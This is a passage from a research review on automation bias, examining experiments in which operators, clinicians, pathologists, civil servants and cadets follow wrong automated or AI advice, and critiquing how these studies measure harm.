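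Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, came closer to what Moray asked for. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare what participants checked with a fixed standard. Participants opened too few of these readings, and those who followed a false diagnosis had generally checked least.

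The study by Bahner and colleagues is the best evidence that complacency exists, though Moray could still object that complete verification is too strict a standard. Fully checking every diagnosis takes much of the time the aid is meant to save. If the aid is nearly always right, the best policy may be to check some diagnoses fully and others hardly at all. The participants checked too little to be certain of the diagnoses, but they may still have checked about as much as was worthwhile.

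Failure to check the readings does not fully explain these errors either. In later experiments with the same kind of simulation, some people opened every reading they needed, saw values that contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues use this finding to distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In weak automation bias, which looks to them like negligence, people follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In strong automation bias, which looks to them like deference, people follow the machine despite being aware of that evidence.

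The distinction is useful but hard for an observer to apply. An eye tracker or a log of mouse clicks will record the same thing whether a person looked at a reading without taking it in or understood it and overruled it. The pilots who remembered signs of fire that never appeared may fit neither description, because they seem to have believed the evidence agreed with the machine.

### One account of both problems

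In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together research on complacency and automation bias, arguing that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. When automation works well for a while, people shift attention to their other tasks. This does no harm as long as nothing goes wrong, so they get no signal that they should shift it back. Attention can lapse even while people are looking at the right display, which would explain why they sometimes look at a contradiction and miss it.

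Their review concluded that both problems occur in experts as well as beginners, and that neither practice nor simple instructions remove them. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, the review also found that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. Workload, time pressure and accountability also affect bias.

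The review's explanation fits the 1993 experiments better than one based on trust alone. If people missed the program's failures only because they trusted it too much, they should also have missed them when they had nothing else to do, and they did not. But automation bias may not always require competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in people doing a single task, mainly in medicine. Reading a scan takes more interpretation than noticing that a gauge has entered a red zone, so a doctor with only one task may still save a lot of effort by not repeating the program's analysis.

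### How reliable does an aid have to be?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies of alarms and other aids that tell people whether something is wrong. The more reliable the aid, the better people performed with it compared with working alone. On the fitted line, the benefit fell to zero at about 70% reliability, and below that people on average did worse with the aid than without it. Performance also depended more on the aid's reliability when workload was high, which suggests that busy people rely on a poor aid because they can't spare the attention to do without it.

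The 70% that designers sometimes treat as a general minimum does not apply to every task. The figures from Skitka's first experiment imply a break-even point of about 80% for that task. On events where the aid worked, students who had it responded correctly about 13 percentage points more often than students without it. On events where it failed, half of them silently and half with a wrong directive, those with the aid responded correctly about 52 points less often. The gains and losses therefore balance when the aid works about four times as often as it fails.

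The prescribing experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues implied a break-even point of only about 41% for missed errors. The medical students often missed errors without help, so even a poor alert could help them catch many more, while Skitka's students did well unaided and had more to lose from a bad aid. Both figures are rough, but they show why designers need to measure how well people do unaided before deciding how good a system has to be.

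### More automation, worse failures

Automated systems differ in how much of a job they do. Some only gather and display information, while others analyse it, recommend an action or carry the action out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse, and they had a poorer grasp of what was going on.

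The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. A display that shows an engine's temperature rising leaves the pilot to decide what to do, and so gives the pilot a reason to check the other instruments. A message to shut the engine down removes that reason. This explanation fits the results of the engine-fire study and of Skitka's wrong directives, although neither study compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action.

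Eighteen experiments are few for such a broad claim, and some did not measure every outcome. The analysis provides stronger evidence for the direction of the relationship than for its size. Most participants had far less practice than professional operators of such systems.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, because more automation had not produced the usual routine benefit either. That objection is fair, since the theory predicts a trade-off between benefit and harm. But because the simulator study found neither, researchers can't yet assume either one in a real control room.

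### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Suppose a supervisor looks at 10,000 outputs from an automated system. Something appears odd in 80% of the outputs that are wrong, but also in 5% of those that are fine. The supervisor's eyesight and knowledge stay the same, and only the failure rate changes:

| | 1 output in 10 is wrong | 1 output in 1,000 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 10 |
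| Wrong outputs that look odd | 800 | 8 |
| Correct outputs that look odd | 450 | About 500 |
| Chance that an odd-looking output is wrong | 64% | 1.6% |

Nearly two in three odd-looking outputs from the less reliable system are real failures, compared with fewer than one in 60 from the more reliable system. Most people supervising the more reliable system will soon start to ignore outputs that look only mildly odd. If they investigate only the very odd ones, and 40% of wrong outputs look that odd, they will miss 60% of failures instead of 20%.

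The supervisor of the more reliable system still misses far fewer failures in total, six compared with 200. Better automation is therefore worth having in this example, even though the person checking it is much less likely to catch any given failure. But it is risky to count on that person as a strong second safeguard, because someone who caught 80% of errors in a trial full of errors may catch only 40% in use.

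Experiments on visual search support this reasoning, although they involve no automation. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that people in such experiments get used to answering "no" and press the key too quickly. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic luggage images and found that people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. Hasty responses explain part of the effect in simple tasks, but apparently not all of it in harder ones.

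People also become more likely to miss a failure the longer they monitor a system. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had people watch for one failure in a half-hour session. When people had several tasks to do, they were less likely to notice the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

Most monitoring experiments have used failure rates far above those of a well-built system. In the 1993 study, even the better program missed one malfunction in eight. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100. If an aid missed only one event in 1,000, a participant working at the pace of that experiment would need about 67 hours to encounter six silent failures. Researchers can't easily run such long sessions, so they make failures common, and participants learn within minutes that they need to watch the machine. These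 experiments are therefore more likely to understate than overstate the share of failures people miss when failures are rare, at least where the failures are equally easy to see.

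## Does wrong AI advice lead clinicians into error?

Wrong automated advice leads clinicians into errors they would have avoided alone. Experiments have found this with heart tracings, brain scans and prescriptions. It is much less clear how often this happens, because researchers compare wrong advice with different baselines and divide the errors by different totals.

### The 26% figure

The most quoted estimate comes from Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), who reviewed 74 studies and found that wrong advice from a clinical decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Only four of the studies contributed to that figure. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, gives the data. Three of the four tested how doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs) with and without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug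 infusions, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

| Study | Wrong decisions with the faulty aid | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECGs, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) |
| ECGs, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) |
| Drug infusions, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) |
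| ECGs, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

The faulty aids added about 12 wrong decisions per 100. All four studies found an increase, and their results differ no more than would be expected by chance. But four studies are too few to estimate well how much the true effect varies. The usual formula gives a prediction interval from about 0.95 to 1.66, so a new study of the same kind could plausibly find no effect.

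The pooled interval may also be too narrow. The calculation treats every reading as independent, although 30 doctors supplied all 360 readings in the 2003 study. The totals for the 2009 study are exactly twice the number of residents Goddard mentions in the text, so the analysis may count each resident twice. Leaving that study out would lower the pooled ratio only slightly, to about 1.23.

The age of the aids matters more, because they date from 1995 to 2009 and none resembles an AI system that marks a suspicious area on a scan or generates a fluent written argument for a diagnosis. The 26% figure is good evidence that the effect exists, since each study had a comparison without the aid, but it is a poor estimate of the effect's size with current systems.

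### Does the difficulty of checking explain it?

Having to do several tasks at once helped to explain why people missed failures in the monitoring experiments, but it cannot explain the errors of a doctor whose only task is to read a single ECG. To find an explanation, Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined 40 studies, six of them from health care, and rated how hard it was to verify the automation's output in each task. When people showed automation bias despite having only one task, that task typically required a diagnosis, and the automation's output was hard to verify.

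This suggests that people follow wrong advice when checking it would take a lot of effort. One study that Goddard describes is consistent with this explanation. It found no automation bias, and its author thought this was mainly because the computer's false alarms looked unlike human mistakes and so were easy to dismiss.

But this pattern comes from studies that differ in many other ways, and Lyell and Coiera found that few of them had tested the bias statistically against a control condition. Lyell and colleagues varied complexity directly in their prescribing experiment and found that neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias. One experiment on medical students doesn't refute the explanation, particularly since its complex cases may not have been hard enough. For now, it's reasonable to guess that the bias is more likely where advice is harder to check.

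### Radiologists and experience

The largest effects come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

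| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but the experiment doesn't show how much harm wrong advice did. Both columns come from readings with a suggestion, so the gap of 60 points among inexperienced readers includes the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. If those readers would have got 60% right alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. Wrong advice almost certainly did some harm, because it is hard to believe that radiologists working alone would have got only one in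 five mammograms right.

A smaller experiment on brain scans does include a baseline without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged the same 20 cases with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

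The nine readers' combined score fell 18 points, from 62% to 44%, and wrong advice alone can explain the fall. The differences between the experience groups are much less certain. Each group supplied 30 readings, apparently from three people looking at ten scans, and three experts whose results held steady are too few to show that expertise protects against wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced readers still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Both experiments suggest that experience helps, but only the smaller one suggests that it can remove the effect of wrong advice.

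In those aneurysm cases the AI raised a false alarm, but AI can also miss a cancer, which can lead the reader to miss it too (an omission error). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. At least some of them therefore seem not to have looked hard enough, rather than having studied the cancer properly and then deferred to the AI.

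### Advice from a language model

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that language models may make automation bias more likely because they explain their answers in confident prose. The review found no study that tested this directly. Such a test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis, some with a fluent explanation and some without.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Physicians who received recommendations containing errors from a language model made less accurate diagnoses than those who received error-free recommendations. All had completed training in using such models, and they were free to ignore the advice. According to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*,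 44 people took part, and the reviewers who scored the answers did not know which advice each participant had seen.

Because physicians were randomly assigned, the trial is good evidence that the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses. It also shows that trained physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice, though it can't show whether training helped because it had no untrained group. The registry entry treats a larger gap between the groups as stronger automation bias. But as in the mammography experiment, error-free advice may have widened the gap by improving one group's diagnoses beyond what its members could do alone. A third group with no advice would have separated this benefit from the harm done by wrong advice.

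### "Negligible" bias in six settings

In apparent contrast, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, conclude that automation bias was "negligible" among more than 300 medical professionals. Their analysis is the closest thing to a newer pooled estimate for clinicians, but it combines only their own team's studies: one each on knee MRI, spinal X-rays and ECGs, and three on endoscopy. The professionals recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was right about 80% of the time.

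The measure rightly uses cases where the clinician's first diagnosis was correct and the AI's was wrong. It is the logarithm of the odds that the clinician switched to the wrong answer relative to the odds that the clinician kept the correct one. A score of zero means both outcomes were equally common. The pooled score was −1.83 in the text but −1.50 in the results table.

Either way, the score is far below zero, which is why Cabitza and colleagues call the bias negligible. But zero is a strange standard for no bias, because a clinician with that score would abandon half of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted. Converted to percentages, the pooled scores mean that clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis in roughly 15% to 20% of the cases where the AI contradicted it. Few hospitals would regard that rate as negligible if the diagnoses were serious.

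Cabitza and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that clinicians more often ignored good advice. When the first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, clinicians kept the wrong diagnosis nearly two-thirds of the time. Some of this caution was reasonable, because the AI was less accurate than the average clinician in two of the six settings, and clinicians who disagreed with the AI could not be sure whether it was right.

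Results also differed greatly between settings. When the AI disagreed with them, radiologists reading knee scans changed their diagnosis 13% of the time, and orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays did so 44% of the time. The second figure is based on only seven specialists and 12 images.

In all six studies, clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, whereas readers in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion while forming their judgment. This difference could explain much of why deference was modest in the six studies and apparently overwhelming in the mammography experiment. The gap could also come from the different tasks and measures, or from the mammography readers having just seen the supposed AI get ten cases right in a row. Still, the six studies are weak evidence that deference will be modest in hospitals where the AI's mark appears on the scan from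 the start.

### Seven per cent of what?

The effect of the denominator is easiest to follow in a study of pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Each expert judged 20 images alone and the same 20 with AI at least two weeks later, for a total of 560 assisted assessments. The study used a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, mainly because most of the images came from sources it had not been trained on.

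Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments, the expert moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38. The researchers divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate of about 7%.

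Most of those 560 assessments could not have shown automation bias. If the AI was right, there was no wrong advice to follow, and if the expert's first estimate was already wrong, the AI could not have spoiled it. A rate that describes the experts' behaviour has to leave those cases out:

rate of harmful switching = correct first judgments that changed to match wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgments that met wrong advice

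The numerator of this fraction is 38. Rosbach and colleagues do not report the denominator. To show how much it matters, the table assumes that experts' first estimates were right in 80% of the assessments where the AI was on the wrong side of the line.

| Images with wrong advice, out of 20 | Assessments with wrong advice | Of these, first estimate correct | Rate of harmful switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
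| 2 | 56 | 45 | 85% |
| 4 | 112 | 90 | 42% |
| 6 | 168 | 134 | 28% |
| 8 | 224 | 179 | 21% |
| 10 | 280 | 224 | 17% |

The reported rate would be 7% in every row, so readers could not tell experts who almost always gave in to wrong advice from those who usually resisted it.

Another of the study's analyses narrows the range. In 234 assessments, the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate. These must include nearly every case in which a correct expert received wrong advice, apart from a few where the true percentage was close to 25%. The rate of harmful switching was therefore probably at least 38 ÷ 234, or 16%, which is more than twice the published figure, and the true rate could be much higher.

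Rosbach and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion, that pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, because they did so in only 67 cases. The same gap undermines this conclusion, since whether 67 is few depends on how often the AI contradicted them. If it did so 400 times, the pathologists were reluctant, but if it did so only 100 times, they accepted its advice in most cases.

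They also cite earlier work in which 6% to 11% of decisions changed from right to wrong, and treat the match with their 7% as a sign that automation bias is similar across specialties. The match is probably a coincidence. The earlier range comes from four studies in Goddard's review, which also used all cases as the denominator. Goddard observed that studies in this field rarely state how accurate the decision aid was, although its accuracy must affect the rate. In two of the four studies, clinicians were searching electronic information resources for answers, not responding to a wrong recommendation.

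*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with breast-imaging residents, instead counts only trials with wrong advice and records automation bias whenever the resident's answer matches the AI's. This is better than dividing by all trials, but the rate includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone, so it overstates the AI's influence, while the pathologists' 7% understates it.

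### Second thoughts without advice

The pathology study has a problem even with the right denominator. People who estimate a percentage by eye often give a different answer the second time. An expert might judge that 30% of the cells are tumour cells in one session and 22% two weeks later, without any outside influence. If the AI were wrong about that image, the change would count as automation bias.

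To measure this, the researchers would have needed a group that judged the images twice without AI. They could also have counted how often experts first agreed with the AI and later switched to disagreeing with it. Random changes should occur in both directions, so that count would show roughly how many of the 38 to discount. This is less of a problem in the six-setting studies, because clinicians gave their final diagnosis right after seeing the advice.

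The problem also affects the study's second main finding, that experts' final estimates shifted towards the AI's even when its advice was poor. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the coefficient was 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate. Where the AI was further from the truth than the expert, its coefficient fell to 0.30 but stayed clearly above zero. Some of this influence is surely real, but the AI and the expert were judging the same images, so an expert who ignored the AI and looked carefully again would also tend to move closer to a good AI estimate.

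Even when AI advice does change a clinician's mind, the clinician may not be deferring blindly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they changed their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Counting reversals can't distinguish doctors who looked again from those who simply deferred, and warnings against over-trust would do little for the doctors who looked again.

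Rosbach and colleagues' findings on time pressure are weaker than they appear. Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, estimates were on average 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it, which the researchers interpret as more severe automation bias. But individual errors varied so much that, with only 19 cases per condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports that reliance on the AI in the harmful cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could also be due to chance. Across all assessments, reliance did rise significantly under time pressure,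 by about 0.06.

### Harm from wrong advice and the effect of all advice

In the pathology study, whether AI helped depends on the measure. The experts' estimates were off by an average of about 12 percentage points with AI, compared with about 14 without it. But 67 estimates switched sides of the 25% line, which can decide whether a test result is trustworthy, and harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones by nine.

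Neither finding is conclusive. A split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance. The improvement in the average was statistically significant, but the AI session always came second, so practice with the images may have contributed. The comparison does show that an AI can improve an average without improving the decisions that depend on it, or even while making them worse.

People who ask whether wrong AI advice harms decisions often slide into asking whether AI does more harm than good. These are separate questions, and a study designed for one usually cannot answer the other:

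| Comparison | What it can show | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice against no advice | Harm when advice is wrong | Goddard's four studies, the aneurysm study |
| Wrong advice against right advice | Harm and benefit added together | Dratsch and colleagues, Qazi and colleagues |
| First judgment against final judgment | Changes for better and worse, with some second thoughts | Cabitza and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues |
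| Access to AI against no access | Net effect, if the AI errs as often as it would in practice | The trial described below |

The last kind of study measures how clinicians perform when they can use an AI that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomized trial by the team that ran the trial of flawed recommendations, involved 60 physicians in Pakistan who had also been trained to use language models. Those with access to a model reasoned better about diagnoses than those without.

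The two trials do not conflict, because an aid can improve overall performance while sometimes misleading its users, as it did with Skitka's students. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs evidence like the trial of access, which measured the overall gain but not how many mistakes the AI caused. Someone designing the checks around the system needs evidence like the trial of flawed advice, because those checks matter only when the AI is wrong. That trial did not test whether the physicians would be better off without the model.

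### Tests with too many errors

In clinical experiments, as in monitoring experiments, the machine fails far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' main set. The AI raised a false alarm in about half of the aneurysm cases, and half of the alerts in the prescribing experiment were wrong.

The effect on the results can be large even if clinicians behave in the same way. Suppose clinicians are right in 800 of 1,000 cases before they see any advice, and the AI is equally likely to err whether or not they are right. Suppose also that they abandon 17% of their correct judgments when the AI is wrong and accept its correction of 35% of their mistakes when it is right, which are close to the rates in the six settings.

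| Share of advice that is wrong | Correct judgments spoiled | Mistakes corrected | Net change per 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 68 | 35 | −33 |
| 20% | 27 | 56 | +29 |
| 5% | 7 | 67 | +60 |

If half of the advice were wrong, a researcher who divided harmful changes by all cases would report an automation bias rate of about 7% and find that the AI made things worse. If 5% were wrong, the same clinicians would have a rate of 0.7% and would benefit substantially. The middle row uses the same error rate as Cabitza and colleagues. Its net gain of about 3 percentage points is close to the 3.5 they found when they pooled their studies (their abstract gives 2).

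Tests in which the advice is often wrong therefore exaggerate how often automation bias will occur in practice and understate the overall benefit of a good system. The rate of harmful switching, 17% in every row, seems safer to apply to practice, but this assumes that clinicians treat advice the same way at every error rate. If frequent errors keep clinicians alert, as they probably do in monitoring experiments, these tests understate how often clinicians would follow a given piece of wrong advice.

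The mix of patients in these tests is also unusual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how radiologists assessed a set of screening mammograms in which half of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. A radiologist who keeps finding cancers may become more likely to suspect cancer in the next mammogram, whatever the AI suggests. The study could compare the test results with the original assessments of the same mammograms from routine screening. Most experiments on automation bias have no such record.

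Evidence from patients' care avoids both problems, but it is rare. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. The study rightly counts only wrong readings in its denominator, but it has no comparison with clinicians reading unaided, so some of them might have misread the ECG anyway. Still, these errors had consequences for patients, and their rate is roughly comparable to the 15% to 20% in the six simulated settings.

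## Does deference to wrong advice appear outside medicine?

People outside medicine also give up right answers when an AI contradicts them. But when researchers compared an AI with a human adviser, people deferred to the human about as much. It is less clear how often wrong advice misleads people, partly because researchers have used measures of reliance that combine good decisions with bad ones.

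### Decisions about teachers

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

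| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the human? | Selective adherence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In Study 2, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction did not significantly change this effect. Even a neutral algorithm could therefore lead to biased decisions if people act on its advice mainly when it confirms what they already suspect.

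But the result did not replicate in Study 3, the largest of the three. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this is because they ran Study 3 shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal may have made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public at any time, or the Study 2 result may have been a fluke. Selective adherence will remain an open question until someone repeats the experiment when there has been no recent scandal of this kind.

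The finding on algorithms and human experts is firmer because three experiments gave the same result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe it as a lack of automation bias, but their experiments had no group without advice, so participants may have followed bad predictions from both sources. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction labeled as an algorithm's than one labeled as a human expert's, which is evidence against algorithm appreciation in this setting.

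### The curve linking AI knowledge to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI in a military task. They cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because of errors by an automated identification system. In their experiment, about 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

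Participants practised on five aircraft with feedback and then judged ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each of the ten, and some features were hidden. After most of the ten answers, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

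People changed 23% of their answers after a recommendation. Because the recommendations were random, about half would have agreed with the person's first answer. If people rarely changed their answer when the recommendation agreed with it, they must have changed it nearly half of the time when the recommendation disagreed.

People didn't consistently switch more often for the AI than for the human here either. When the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, people switched most often for the human analyst, but when the instructions described it as still in testing, they switched more often for the AI.

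Horowitz and Kahn's main hypothesis was that people with no background in AI would distrust it, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it about the right amount. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1, and fitted a curve to how often people switched after AI advice. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

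This is weak evidence for the claim, for two reasons. The outcome measure includes any switch, so correcting a mistake on the AI's advice counts the same as abandoning a right answer. Participants also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly on average, when guessing would have given 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, so a higher rate of switching does not show more automation bias.

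The fall at the top of the curve is also doubtful. Leaving out the other variables in the model, the fitted curve is:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × index − 1.547 × index²

If the switching rate is 20% at an index of 0, this formula gives about 19% at 0.86, the highest score anyone had, and 16% at 1. Horowitz and Kahn call the people at one end averse to AI and those at the other well calibrated, but by this formula the two groups would switch about equally often.

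The fitted curve peaks at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. So the curve rises for most respondents, and more background in AI goes with more switching. The raw averages peak earlier, near the average score, so the position of the peak depends on the method.

An analysis in the appendix is more relevant because it separates good switches from bad ones. Among people who had done poorly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at cases where AI advice led someone to correct a mistake or spoil a right answer. Corrections made up around 50% of these cases for people with the least AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that people who know more about AI use its advice better, although the analysis covers only part of the sample and few people scored high on AI background.

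### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

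When the AI was wrong, the predicted rate of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, though they accept that they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in many other ways:

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of the experiment | 2025 | 2022 |
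| Country | United States | Nine countries |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| AI background index | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The predicted rates adjust for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, sex and age, but not for country, year or recruitment method. The cadets' course director invited them by email and offered a little course credit, and 45% of them completed the survey, while the members of the public came from survey samples. ChatGPT also appeared between the two experiments, or near the end of the first, so the cadets had probably seen far more AI errors than the public had.

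The difference in practice scores is the most troubling. The cadets could do the task, while the public did barely better than chance, and people who know the answer have little reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues found no link in their model between practice scores and following wrong advice, which counts against skill as the explanation. But five two-way practice choices are a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for them probably removes only part of the difference. In the full nine-country sample, people who got every practice aircraft right switched after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% for people who got none right.

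The gap between the groups may be wider than the published rates suggest. Like the pathologists' 7%, those rates appear to include cases where the person's first answer was already wrong. If first answers were right as often as they were in practice, cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and the public gave up about 35%. But many of the public's right answers would have been lucky guesses, and giving up a guess doesn't really show a lack of vigilance.

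Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate regardless of the description. Neither group responded significantly more to the AI than to the human analyst.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice. They put the rate of algorithm aversion in the experiment at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. Rejecting right advice could matter a great deal in combat. They say the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane.

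Those figures can't be an accurate measure of rejected advice. Cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it was right in roughly 258 of them. If 77% of their first answers were right, they could have rejected right advice in at most about 60 rounds, but the count of algorithm aversion is 229. That count must include cadets whose first answer was right and who kept it when the AI agreed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether cadets reject good advice too often.

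### Checking figures from a language model

Employers increasingly ask people to check a language model's output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the online annotation experiment featured in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studied a simple version of this job. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that the AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves and copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on such tables.

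How often people accepted a wrong figure depended heavily on the kind of mistake:

| Mistake in the AI's figure | Share who accepted it |
| --- | --- |
| Misspelt or invented, such as two digits confused | 18% |
| Taken from the wrong year or category | About 23% |
| Against the rules for which emissions count | 69% |

People caught most of the mistakes they could find by comparing the figure with the table, but missed most of those that required understanding the rules, even though the rules were on the screen.

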